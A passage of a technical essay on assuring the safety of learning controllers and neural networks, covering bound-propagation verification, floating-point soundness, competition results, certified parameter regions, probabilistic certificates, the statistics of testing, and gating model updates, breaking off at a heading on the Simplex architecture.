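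1. Since x lies between 0 and 2, x − 1 lies between −1 and 1. So does 1 − x, but the minus sign swaps the ends, so the largest x gives the smallest value.
2. The function max(0, z) never falls when z rises, so the program can apply it to the two ends of each interval. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1.
3. Adding the lower ends and the upper ends puts y between 0 and 2.

This proves in a single pass through the network that y never exceeds 2.5 for any of infinitely many inputs. But the bound is loose, because the network computes the distance between x and 1, which is never more than 1. The interval method allows for h₁ and h₂ both being 1, although h₁ is 1 only at x = 2 and h₂ only at x = 0. The method would therefore fail to prove that y ≤ 1.5, even though it is true.

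The looseness grows with depth because each layer starts from the previous layer's overestimates. Suppose one layer turns two numbers a and b, both between 0 and 1, into a + b and a − b, and the next layer takes half the sum and half the difference of those, with no max step in either layer. The result is a and b again, so their true ranges are still [0, 1]. The computed intervals, however, go from [0, 1] to [0, 2] and [−1, 1], and then to [−0.5, 1.5] for both outputs, which is twice as wide as at the start. After ten such pairs of layers, the intervals are 1,024 times as wide as the true ranges.

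A method called CROWN bounds each neuron's output with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. While z is between −1 and 1, max(0, z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2. Substituting z = x − 1 gives h₁ ≤ x/2, and substituting z = 1 − x gives h₂ ≤ 1 − x/2. When the program adds these, the x terms cancel and leave y ≤ 1, which is the exact maximum. The lines preserve the information that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same x. This takes more computation, because in a deep network the program has to trace the lines back through all the earlier layers for each layer whose bounds it needs.

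Another remedy, called branch and bound, is to split the problem into cases and bound each one. For x between 0 and 1, h₁ is always 0, so plain intervals give y ≤ 1. They give the same bound for x between 1 and 2, where h₂ is always 0. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which Le and Cao used, combines splitting with lines whose slopes it adjusts to tighten the bounds. Splitting can settle any problem of this kind in principle, but a network with n undecided units may need up to 2ⁿ cases. Verification is NP-complete even for simple networks, and no known algorithm solves every NP-complete problem quickly.

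Running times vary enormously as a result. The ACAS Xu networks have only 300 units each, but the original proofs took anything from seconds to days, and some never finished. The field's annual competition now allows tools about two minutes per proof. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a harder set of 60 problems, all on networks that classify small images and were trained to make proofs easier. α,β-CROWN had already failed to solve 18 of them within 1,000 seconds each. Many controllers are closer in size to the ACAS Xu networks, and for them a proof is often realistic.

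### From exact numbers to the program that runs

Most neural network verifiers treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers round after almost every operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias et al., 2025) shows the difference with SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), a function that some networks apply at each unit. In exact arithmetic, a larger x always gives a larger result. In the usual 32-bit format, x = 15 gives 0.9375, but x = 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994, which is smaller. The program can therefore violate a property that was correctly proved for the exact function.

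Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that this problem affects even verifiers that round every interval outwards for safety. For example, a verifier that computes 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 in double precision gets the interval [1, 1], which is exactly right. If the deployed program adds the same numbers in the order 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, it gets 0, which is outside the interval. On a shared server, the order can change with the batch size, and Szász and colleagues know of no verifier whose proofs are sound when the order varies unpredictably.

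Manino and colleagues found some evidence on how often rounding matters in practice. They translated networks from the annual competition into C code and reran the known counterexamples, which are inputs that break a property. For 2 of the 208 properties, none of the counterexamples still worked, but the researchers had no comparable way to check the properties that tools had proved.

Engineers could close the gap by verifying the program itself. General software verifiers can in principle do this, since they reason about C code and its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 programs, ranging from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They already knew the right answer for 581 of these, because they had either built the program to have that answer or tried every possible input. The other 331 came from the annual competition. For those, they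 relied on counterexamples that still worked in the C code, and otherwise trusted the competing tools' verdicts that a network was safe. Each verifier had 15 minutes of computing time per program. On average, the verifiers were right on 11 per cent of the programs, wrong on 3 per cent, and reached no verdict on the rest.

The 3 per cent figure makes the tools look better than they were, because they so rarely reached a verdict. Of their 1,018 definite verdicts, 225 (22 per cent) were wrong. Nearly all of these were false alarms, in which a tool reported a fault that did not exist. Only ten were false assurances of safety, all from the same tool. The tools also did worse on larger programs. The average tool was right on 42 per cent of the programs containing a single layer, but on less than 10 per cent in every category of whole networks.

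The tools can improve quickly once their developers know about the errors. The 2023 version of one verifier, ESBMC, gave 295 wrong verdicts on these programs. An earlier edition of the benchmark exposed the bug behind many of them, and the 2024 version gave no wrong verdicts. The next version solved more programs but gave ten new wrong verdicts.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that hardware can also affect a verdict. Each tool either proves a property or produces a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it. In 2025 they noticed for the first time that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another, because of rounding. The organisers could therefore reject a counterexample that was valid on the machine where the tool found it.

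The organisers scored the contest twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. They counted 62 verdicts as wrong under strict scoring and 495 with the tolerance. One tool, SobolBox, accounted for 382 of the additional errors, apparently because its claimed proofs now conflicted with counterexamples from other tools.

Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance relaxes the property being checked, so one tool can correctly prove the original property while another correctly finds a counterexample to the relaxed one. In 2026 the organisers instead ran every counterexample in one fixed software environment. A counterexample that narrowly missed the output limit still earned full points, but it did not count as evidence against a tool that had claimed a proof. The organisers acknowledge that the fixed environment makes borderline results repeatable but does not settle what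 would happen on other machines.

Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. In the main part of the 2026 contest, α,β-CROWN won again, with more than 3,000 correct answers and one wrong or unsupported answer. Vibecheck, which was written largely by AI ("vibe-coded"), came second with no wrong or unsupported answers. NeuralSAT came fourth with 94.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but a claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check. Some verifiers therefore write out a proof that a much simpler program can check, so users need to trust only that program and not the verifier. The competition's organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

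For a small controller, engineers can avoid much of the trouble with rounding. They can use integers, which add up to the same total in any order as long as the numbers don't overflow, so a verifier can reproduce the total exactly. They can also leave a margin. If rounding never changes the output by more than 0.01, a proof that the exact output stays below 2.49 also shows that the computed output stays below a limit of 2.5. Engineers would still have to prove the 0.01 bound for their hardware and software.

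### Certificates for a range of parameters

All the certificates so far apply to one fixed θ, but in a learning system θ changes with every update. Engineers can deal with this by assigning intervals to the parameters as well as to the inputs.

Suppose the output is θx, with x between 0 and 2 and θ between 0.9 and 1.1. The largest possible output is 1.1 × 2 = 2.2, so a limit of 2.5 holds for every θ in the interval. As long as θ stays in that interval, the limit holds regardless of the training data or learning rule. If an update changed θ to 1.3, the output could reach 2.6 and exceed the limit.

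Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, turn this into a general method. They look for the largest connected region around the current parameters in which every setting meets the requirement. If an update would leave the region, they move the updated parameters to the nearest point inside it. In the example, θ can safely go up to 1.25, so an update to 1.3 would become 1.25.

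For a real network, finding the largest region of any shape is intractable, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues restrict the search to simple shapes such as boxes, in which each parameter has its own interval. This excludes some safe settings. Suppose the output is θ₁x + θ₂, starting from θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0, with the same limit of 2.5. The largest box centred on that point lets θ₁ vary by up to 0.125 either way and θ₂ by up to 0.25. The setting θ₁ = 1.2, θ₂ = 0 lies outside this box, although it is safe because its output never exceeds 2.4. A smaller box that lets θ₁ vary by 0.2 and θ₂ by 0.1 would include it. Because the largest region is not always the most useful, they also describe ways to leave more room for the parameters that later tasks will probably need.

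Their requirements are averages, such as accuracy on an earlier task over all the inputs the system might receive. They can only estimate such an average from a finite sample, so the guarantee has a small probability of being wrong. If the system learns several tasks in turn, its parameters have to stay where the regions for all the tasks overlap, which leaves less room with each new task.

### SafeAdapt

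*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies this method to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The trained network, called a policy, assigns a probability to each available action. The aim is to let a policy that is safe at one task learn another while staying safe at the first.

The method requires an engineer to supply a rule that identifies unsafe actions. An action is unsafe if it has any chance of leading directly to a forbidden state, such as a hole in the ice. In phase 1, a program uses this rule to find every state with at least one unsafe action and lists the safe actions in each.

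In phase 2, the program searches for the largest box of parameters in which the policy always chooses a safe action in those states. The policy chooses the most probable action, which can switch abruptly as the parameters change, but the search needs a quantity that changes smoothly. Anisimov and colleagues therefore use the total probability of the safe actions. If there are M safe actions and their total probability is above M/(M + 1), at least one of them has a probability above 1/(M + 1). The unsafe actions together have a probability below 1/(M + 1), so the most probable action must be safe.

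With two safe actions and one unsafe action, the threshold is two thirds. If the total probability of the safe actions is below that, the policy's choice may be safe or unsafe. For example, if the safe actions have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 and the unsafe one has 0.40, the policy chooses a safe action. If the safe actions have 0.38 and 0.23 and the unsafe one has 0.39, the total is higher but the policy chooses the unsafe action. To check a whole box, the program runs interval bound propagation with intervals for the parameters, which gives a lower bound on the total.

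In phase 3, the policy learns the new task with an ordinary training algorithm, and after each update the program clips every parameter to its interval.

The researchers tested SafeAdapt on two small games, with ten seeds each. In Frozen Lake, played on a 4 × 4 grid, the player has to reach a goal without falling into a hole, and the holes are in different places in the new task. In Poisoned Apple, played on a 5 × 5 grid, the player collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones. The researchers compared SafeAdapt with unrestricted training and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to parameters that mattered for the old task but sets no hard limit on those changes.

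| Game and method | Original task: risky states with a safe choice | Original task: runs with no unsafe action | Original task: reward | New task: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, unrestricted | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
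| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

In Frozen Lake, unrestricted training left the policy safe in 88 per cent of the risky states, but the few bad choices lay on its usual route, so nine runs in ten ended in a hole. SafeAdapt prevented this without performing any worse on the new task. On larger lakes, up to 8 × 8, it remained completely safe on the original task but did slightly worse on the new one.

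Poisoned Apple is weaker evidence, because all three methods completed every run safely. SafeAdapt was better only in states that the runs never reached. Learning the new task reduced the policy's reward on the original one from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with unrestricted training. The certificate guarantees only that the policy still avoids poisoned apples, so the policy can get worse at collecting the good ones.

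The guarantee also covers only the original task. When the policy moves to a new lake, it has only rewards to learn from, and there is no proof that it will avoid the new holes. The guarantee also requires the policy to always take the action it rates most probable. If it sampled from its probabilities instead, as chatbots usually do, it would sometimes take an unsafe action even inside the certified box.

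Extending the method from a grid to an aircraft would be difficult. The program has to go through every risky state, but an aircraft's speed and height vary continuously. The rule for unsafe actions looks only one step ahead, whereas a pilot's mistake can make a crash unavoidable long before it happens. Interval bounds also get looser in larger networks, so the certified box could become too small for the policy to learn much. An engineer with a complete list of unsafe actions could block them during operation, although Anisimov and colleagues object that this can hide a policy's forgetting instead of preventing it.

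### Bounding the probability of failure

In many stochastic systems, nobody can rule out an unsafe state altogether, because a long enough run of bad luck will always lead to one. An engineer can still try to prove that the probability is low. The usual tool is a supermartingale, a quantity that never rises on average. The engineer looks for a function V that gives every state a danger score, with three properties:

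- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the average of V over the possible next states is no higher than its present value.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the value of V at the start.

We can show this by stopping each run as soon as it becomes unsafe. The average score at any later time is still no higher than the starting score. If a fraction p of the runs have become unsafe by then, those runs contribute at least p to the average. Scores are never negative, so the other runs can't bring the average below p. Therefore p can't exceed the starting score, however long the system runs.

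Suppose a controller's error halves each minute with probability 0.8 and doubles with probability 0.2, and an error of 80 or more is unsafe. With V = error/80, the average next score is 0.8 × ½ + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 times the present one. V qualifies because this factor is at most 1. If the error starts at 10, the probability of ever reaching 80 is therefore at most 10/80, or 12.5 per cent. Squaring V raises the factor to 0.8 × ¼ + 0.2 × 4 = 1, which is still low enough, and reduces the bound to 1/64, or about 1.6 per cent, which is the exact probability in this case. Cubing V gives a factor of 1.7, which is too high. Most of the work in this method is finding a good V.

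For the water tank whose pump jams one minute in ten, with θ = 0.5, a shortfall of d litres becomes 0.4d in a normal minute and 0.9d + 10 when the pump jams. A shortfall of 60 litres counts as unsafe. Nine jams in a row are enough to cause one, and such a run is certain to happen eventually, so no V can give a useful bound for unlimited time.

The engineer can instead allow the average score to rise slightly each minute and add up the rises. With V = (d/60)⁴, the average rise is never more than 0.00037. Starting from no shortfall, the probability of an unsafe level within an hour is therefore at most 60 × 0.00037, or about 2.2 per cent. This bound is correct but very loose. A normal minute reduces any safe shortfall to 24 litres or less, so reaching an unsafe level takes at least seven jams in a row, and the chance of that within an hour is below one in 100,000. A better V would tighten the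 bound.

A certificate like this also works for a learning controller if its conditions hold for every θ the controller may use. With θ between 0.5 and 0.9, a normal minute multiplies the shortfall by a number between 0 and 0.4. The average next score is then never higher than with θ = 0.5, so the bound of 2.2 per cent holds however the controller changes θ within that range.

When the controller is a neural network, people can rarely find V by hand. Researchers often train a second network to serve as V, then use bound propagation to check the conditions over the whole range of states. Kaulen and colleagues describe nine similar competition problems, though with a certificate that rules out unsafe states entirely. The controller, the equations of motion and the certificate form one network, and the verifier has to cover every state within given limits. The problems have two to six state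 variables, while a basic model of an aircraft in flight has twelve.

The tank's bound applies only if the pump jams no more than one minute in ten, and engineers can only estimate the real rate by watching the pump.

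## How much testing can show when behaviour varies

A pump that jams one minute in ten works normally in 90 per cent of one-minute tests, so one successful test is very weak evidence that a pump rarely jams. The same applies to any system whose results vary, whether because of random sampling, rounding or different inputs.

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. The probability that n trials all succeed is

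(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−pn)

If pn is 3, the right-hand side is just under 5 per cent. A system with a failure probability of 3/n or more would therefore have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all n trials. Statisticians express this by saying that n successes in n trials show, with 95 per cent confidence, that p is below about 3/n.

| Trials, all successful | Exact 95% limit on p | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
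| 1 | 95% | – |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |

After a single success, we can say at this level of confidence only that the system fails less than 95 per cent of the time. Each failure during the test raises the limit, to about 4.7/n after one and 6.3/n after two.

The same calculation applies to training runs. If ten networks trained with different seeds all meet a requirement, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident only that at least 74 per cent of such training runs would meet it. Raising the 74 per cent to 95 per cent at the same confidence level takes 59 runs with no failures.

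The trials must be independent and resemble actual use. The deterministic program with 10,000 equally likely inputs fails on 3 of them. Running one input a thousand times gives the same result every time, so it counts as one trial. A thousand inputs drawn at random count as a thousand trials, though the program would still have a 74 per cent chance of passing them all. With a chatbot, both the questions and the answers to each question vary. Asking it 20 questions 50 times each shows fairly well how it handles those questions, but they may not include any that it nearly always gets wrong.

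### Why structural coverage says little about a neural network

Software engineers also judge tests by how much of the program they exercise, a measure called structural coverage. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, requires a strict form of it for the most critical programs, in which the tests have to exercise all the conditions that contribute to a decision (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021, *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*). Suppose a warning should sound when an aircraft is low and its wheels are up. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true. If a programmer wrote "or" instead of "and", the last two tests would reveal it.

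This works because ordinary programs consist largely of decisions, and different inputs take different paths through them. A neural network, however, does nearly the same multiplications and additions for every input. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100 per cent coverage.

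The small network from the discussion of proofs, y = max(0, x − 1) + max(0, 1 − x), shows how little that means. Any value of x runs the whole formula, and would still do so if training had produced 1.5 − x instead of 1 − x. A stricter measure treats each max as a decision with two outcomes, but testing x = 0 and x = 2 produces both outcomes for both units. In a network with 300 units, as few as two tests might do the same, although there can be up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of outcomes. Structural coverage is still useful for the ordinary code around a network, such as the code that reads the sensors. For the network itself, engineers rely more on proofs and on statistics from many trials.

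### One failure in a billion hours

Showing that a failure is very rare takes more trials than anyone could run. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write that the most frequently quoted requirement is probably the one for civil airliners, a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. If each hour counts as a trial, the 3/n rule requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to show that a system meets this limit.

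The requirement is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. The fleet would fly about 100 million hours in that time, which is only a thirtieth of the evidence needed.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, set a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. They calculated that testing a system that just meets this target would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce a single failure with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side. They add that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

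They also considered ways to shorten the test, one of which is to find and fix faults and extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer. In one program, removing the first few faults cut the probability of failure per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. If that trend continued, removing 23 faults would bring the program to the target, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

Another option is to test faster than real time. If a computer can test one input in a tenth of a second, a system that handles only one input a day could be tested to the same target in about 1.3 years. This doesn't help much with flight controllers, which handle ten or more inputs a second. The tester also has to work out whether each answer was correct.

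A third idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in a million inputs, independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Testing can measure each version's failure rate, but this calculation holds only if the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because different people make mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

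Neural networks trained with different seeds have this problem too. Summers and Dinneen trained image networks that were each wrong on about 10 per cent of photographs. Two networks disagreed on only 10.7 per cent, so both must have been wrong on the same photographs at least 4 per cent or so of the time, compared with about 1 per cent if their mistakes were independent.

Testing can support more modest targets. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear industry guidelines at the time did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would support that figure. The plant then needs separate protection to reach a lower overall risk.

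### Evidence from before the test

The 3/n rule ignores how engineers built the system, what they proved about it, and how similar systems have performed. It also doesn't give the probability that the system is safe. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95 per cent confidence means an unacceptable system would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. Bayesian statistics does give a probability that the system is acceptable, but it requires a prior, a statement of how probable the different failure rates seemed before the test.

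Littlewood and Strigini show how much depends on the prior. For an observer with no prior knowledge, they arrive at a simple rule. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of at least t more such hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half, and the chance of another million is about one in a thousand. In one version of their formula, prior belief has the same effect as b extra failure-free hours, so b + t₀ replaces t₀. Someone who wants even odds of a million more hours, but will test for only a thousand, needs a prior belief worth 999,000 hours, so the test adds almost nothing.

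They doubt that anyone can justify so strong a belief. If a development method has succeeded on all ten previous projects, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, it still has a one in twelve chance of failing on the next, even assuming that the new project is like the old ones. Combining a good development record with a long test gives more confidence than either does alone, but in their view not dramatically more.

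Zhao and colleagues are more optimistic, at least for less extreme targets. Their example is a self-driving car that must be at least as safe as human drivers in the United States, who had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. The 3/n rule requires 275 million miles without a fatality. But suppose the engineers are 90 per cent sure, before any road test, that the car is a hundred times safer than a human, perhaps because it has a simple and thoroughly verified emergency system.

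Zhao and colleagues don't ask for a complete prior, because people would have to invent most of it. They take only the statement "90 per cent sure" and look for the prior consistent with it that makes the test results least reassuring. If there are no fatalities, this worst case puts 90 per cent of the probability on a car exactly a hundred times safer than a human, and 10 per cent on one that only just misses the requirement. The odds in favour of the safe car are then 9 to 1, and 95 per cent confidence means odds of 19 to 1. After 69 million miles without a fatality, the odds are

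9 × 0.992 / 0.470 = 19

Here 0.992 is the probability that the safe car would get this far without a fatality, and 0.470 is the probability that the inadequate car would. The required distance is a quarter of the original 275 million miles. If the engineers start out only 10 per cent sure that the car is safe, the required distance rises to 476 million miles.

The calculation is sound, but the inadequate car would pass this shorter test 47 per cent of the time. Nearly all the confidence comes from the initial 90 per cent. If the engineers had started at 95 per cent, they would have needed no road test. The method is therefore only as reliable as the evidence for that starting figure. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) likewise concludes that choosing Bayesian statistics doesn't in itself justify less real-world driving.

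With this method, if the only prior knowledge is about a fatality rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers, no amount of fatality-free driving can show that the true rate is even lower.

### When the tested system is not the one in use

All of these calculations assume that the tested system is the one people will use. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a claim about reliability only if they use the same version of the software. A frozen model can meet this condition, but a learning system that updates every hour will go through a thousand versions in a thousand hours of testing, and the tests will not have covered the next one.

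The statistics are still useful when the version changes between trials. Let pᵢ be the failure probability of the version in trial i. The probability of no failures is at most e^(−(p₁ + … + pₙ)), so n successes show with 95 per cent confidence that the average of the pᵢ was below 3/n. But that average describes only the versions already tested. The next update could produce a controller that always fails, however good the earlier record was.

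Butler and Finelli mention only in a footnote the case where the failure probability changes over time. Testers would then have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest, which takes even more testing than the amounts Butler and Finelli already consider infeasible.

An engineer can sometimes restore the condition by choosing larger trials. Suppose a flight controller starts every flight with the same parameters and discards what it has learned after landing. Each flight, including the learning during it, can then count as one trial. After 300 successful flights in realistic and independently varied conditions, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of flights would fail. If the controller keeps its parameters from one flight to the next, a single trial must cover the aircraft's whole life.

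Another option is to carry over some evidence from the old version. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues develop a conservative Bayesian method for this in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, and Zhao and colleagues apply the idea to an update of their self-driving car. The old version has driven the 69 million miles it needed for 95 per cent confidence, and they ask how far the new version must drive without a fatality to reach the same confidence.

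| Prior confidence that the update is no less safe | Further miles without a fatality |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

A doubt of 1 per cent requires 19 million miles of testing because the old version's safety record can't show whether the update damaged anything. At 80 per cent, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, since the strong prior belief applied directly only to the old version. Such a test might be tolerable for one major release, but it could never be completed for a system that learns every day.

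Even trying to fix a known fault raises this problem. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a bad fix can make a program less reliable, with no limit on how much less. The only way they see to gain confidence in a fix is to run the program for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

### Testing each update before adopting it

Learning does not have to take effect immediately. The system can keep its current parameters, work out an update in the background, and adopt it only after a test. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, built a reinforcement learning method on this principle. Its steps are:

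1. Collect data while the current policy is in use, and set aside four fifths of it for testing.
2. Use the remaining fifth to find one promising new policy.
3. Use the test data to calculate a value that, with 95 per cent confidence, the new policy's average reward exceeds.
4. Adopt the new policy if this value is at least as high as a chosen baseline, such as the original policy's performance. Otherwise keep the current one and collect more data.

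Importance sampling can test the new policy without running it. Suppose the current policy chooses between actions A and B with equal probability, and the new one would choose A 90 per cent of the time. A would occur 1.8 times as often and B 0.2 times as often, so the program multiplies each recorded reward by the factor for its action and averages the results. This works only if the current policy sometimes takes the actions that the new one would take. In long runs the program multiplies the factors together, so a run with ten A's in a row gets a weight of about 357. A few such runs can dominate the average, and the method then needs a lot of data.

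In one test, a simulated car had to build up momentum to escape from a valley. The basic method found its first improvement with 900 recorded runs when it used a statistical bound that makes no extra assumptions. A less cautious bound, which is only approximately valid, gave improvements after as few as 50 runs. Thomas and colleagues allowed a 5 per cent chance of wrongly accepting a policy, and the actual rate in this task was below 0.6 per cent.

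That 5 per cent applies to each update separately. The original paper stated that the chance of at least one wrong acceptance over k updates is at most 2δ, where δ is the maximum chance of a wrong acceptance in one test. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this limit to kδ. With δ = 0.05, the corrected limit reaches 100 per cent after twenty updates and so guarantees nothing.

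To keep the total risk at 5 per cent however long the system runs, an engineer can give each update a smaller share than the last. A convenient choice for update number t is

δₜ = 6δ / (π²t²)

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so these shares add up to exactly δ, even over infinitely many updates. The cost is that later updates have to pass stricter tests. Showing that a failure probability is below p takes about ln(1/δₜ)/p trials without a failure. For p = 1 per cent and a total allowance of 0.05, the numbers are:

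| Test | Error allowance | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| A single test | 0.05 | 299 |
| 1st update | 0.030 | 348 |
| 10th update | 0.00030 | 806 |
| 100th update | 0.0000030 | 1,265 |

The number of trials grows only with the logarithm of 1/δₜ, so the hundredth update needs about four times as many trials as a single test, although its error allowance is more than 16,000 times smaller. All hundred tests together take about 107,000 trials. A model on Composer's five-hour cycle would reach its hundredth update in about three weeks.

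Stricter tests also reject more good updates. An update that fails on average once in a thousand trials, a tenth of the permitted rate, would pass the 299-trial test 74 per cent of the time but the 1,265-trial test only 28 per cent of the time.

If the engineer knows the number of tests in advance, equal shares can require less evidence. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) divides δ equally among L candidates, and its rate of wrong acceptances stayed at or below 5 per cent in more than 2,000 repetitions. With a hundred planned updates, each would get 0.0005, and the hundredth would need about two and a half times the evidence of a single test instead of four times, but no allowance would remain for any further updates.

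Research on AI agents now uses similar tests. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) applies one to a system of several cooperating agents. It fixes all the candidate updates before collecting new runs to judge them, because a candidate that has already adapted to the test data will look better than it is.

### Updates that improve the average

An update can pass a test of average performance and still ruin one part of what the system does. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) studies this in systems that improve themselves by rewriting their own prompts. The model's weights stay fixed, but deciding which version to deploy is the same problem as in systems whose weights change.

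They divide the tasks into categories and consider rules that reject any update with a large loss in one of them. Checking each update only against the previous version lets small losses add up, as with Composer's releases. Suppose the rule instead allows a measured loss of at most η from the original version in each category. As long as every estimate stays within its error limit, no category's true score can fall more than η plus twice that limit below its starting level, however many updates the rule accepts.

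In simulations where gains in some categories strongly conflicted with gains in others, comparing each new version only with the previous one led to a serious loss in 20 to 58 per cent of runs. A serious loss meant that a category's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell more than 0.2 below its starting value at some point. Comparing with the original version reduced the share of runs with a serious loss to under 1 per cent.

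Hamm and Zhang then ran a real language model, Qwen3-4B, on six categories of mathematical problems. A second copy of the model proposed 50 changes to the prompt, one after another, and a rule accepted or rejected each change. They repeated this 15 times for each of five rules:

| What the rule checked | Average gain in score | Runs with a serious loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, on reused problems | 0.44 | 7 of 15 |
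| Average score, on new problems | 0.40 | 6 of 15 |
| Also each category, against the previous version | 0.34 | 0 of 15 |
| Also each category, against the original version | 0.37 | 0 of 15 |
| Also each category, against its best level so far | 0.34 | 0 of 15 |

In all 13 runs with a serious loss, the average score was above its starting value when the loss appeared. One change raised the average from 0.39 to 0.61 while the geometry score fell from 0.29 to 0.08. Later changes repaired all 13 losses, so a tester who examined only the final prompt would have missed them. In a deployed system, users would have had to work with the bad versions until they were repaired.

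The 3/n rule applies to this experiment too. No losses in 15 runs is compatible with a true loss rate of up to 18 per cent, so the table doesn't show that the last three rules are equally safe. Hamm and Zhang say that these runs, with about four accepted changes each, were too short for losses to build up under the previous-version rule.

Full statistical guarantees for every update required many test problems. With 100 new problems per category for each decision, the simulated system had to require such a large improvement that it accepted only one change in 18,000 runs. With 20,000 per category, it achieved 77 to 86 per cent of the improvement that perfect measurement would have allowed, depending on how strongly the categories conflicted. Reusing a small set requires fewer problems, but the results are misleading. In a separate experiment with ten problems per category, the measured gain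 was 0.068 too high when the model proposing changes had access to those problems, and 0.046 too high when it didn't.

### Succeeding every time

People who use an AI agent for the same kind of job every day need it to succeed each time, and an average success rate can make that sound more likely than it is. A more suitable measure is the probability of succeeding k times in a row. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, this is pᵏ. At 90 per cent per run, the probability of eight successes in a row is

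0.9⁸ = 0.43

The agent would need to succeed 99.4 per cent of the time to have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding in all eight tries. By the same reasoning as before, showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes 468 successful runs in a row. But even an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has a 99.999999 per cent chance of at least one success in eight tries. That figure is relevant when someone can check the results and pick a good one, as with a computer-checked proof, but not when every run has consequences.

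Raising the average success rate to the power k can give the wrong chance of k successes in a row when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails at the tenth. Its average success rate is 90 per cent, and its chance of eight successes in a row on a randomly chosen task is also 90 per cent, because repeating a task never changes the result. A second agent that always succeeds at half of the tasks and succeeds at the others 80 per cent of the time has the same average, but its chance of eight in a row is 58 per cent. Only repeated runs of each task can distinguish these agents.

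A few runs per task give only a very rough estimate of how consistently an agent succeeds. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the standard unbiased estimate of the probability that k runs would all succeed is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure. With ten runs and k = 8, there are 45 possible groups. Ten successes give an estimate of 100 per cent, nine give 20 per cent and eight give 2 per cent. The average over many tasks can still be accurate, but the estimate for any one task is unreliable.

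The runs also have to be independent. An agent that keeps notes or updates its parameters between runs may do better or worse on the eighth run because of the first seven. Testers can restore the agent to the same starting state before each run, which measures how it performs without changes carried over from earlier runs. To measure the agent as people will use it, testers have to repeat the whole sequence of eight runs many times, restoring the starting state only before each sequence, and count how many sequences contain no failure.

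## Limiting a learning controller's actions during operation

Test results and proofs about a learning controller can stop applying after its next update. Engineers can make safety depend less on the controller by putting a much simpler component, a run-time monitor, between it and the machine. The monitor checks the controller's actions and overrides any that could lead to an accident. The engineers then have to verify only the monitor and whatever takes control after an override, neither of which needs to change when the controller learns.

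### The Simplex architecture

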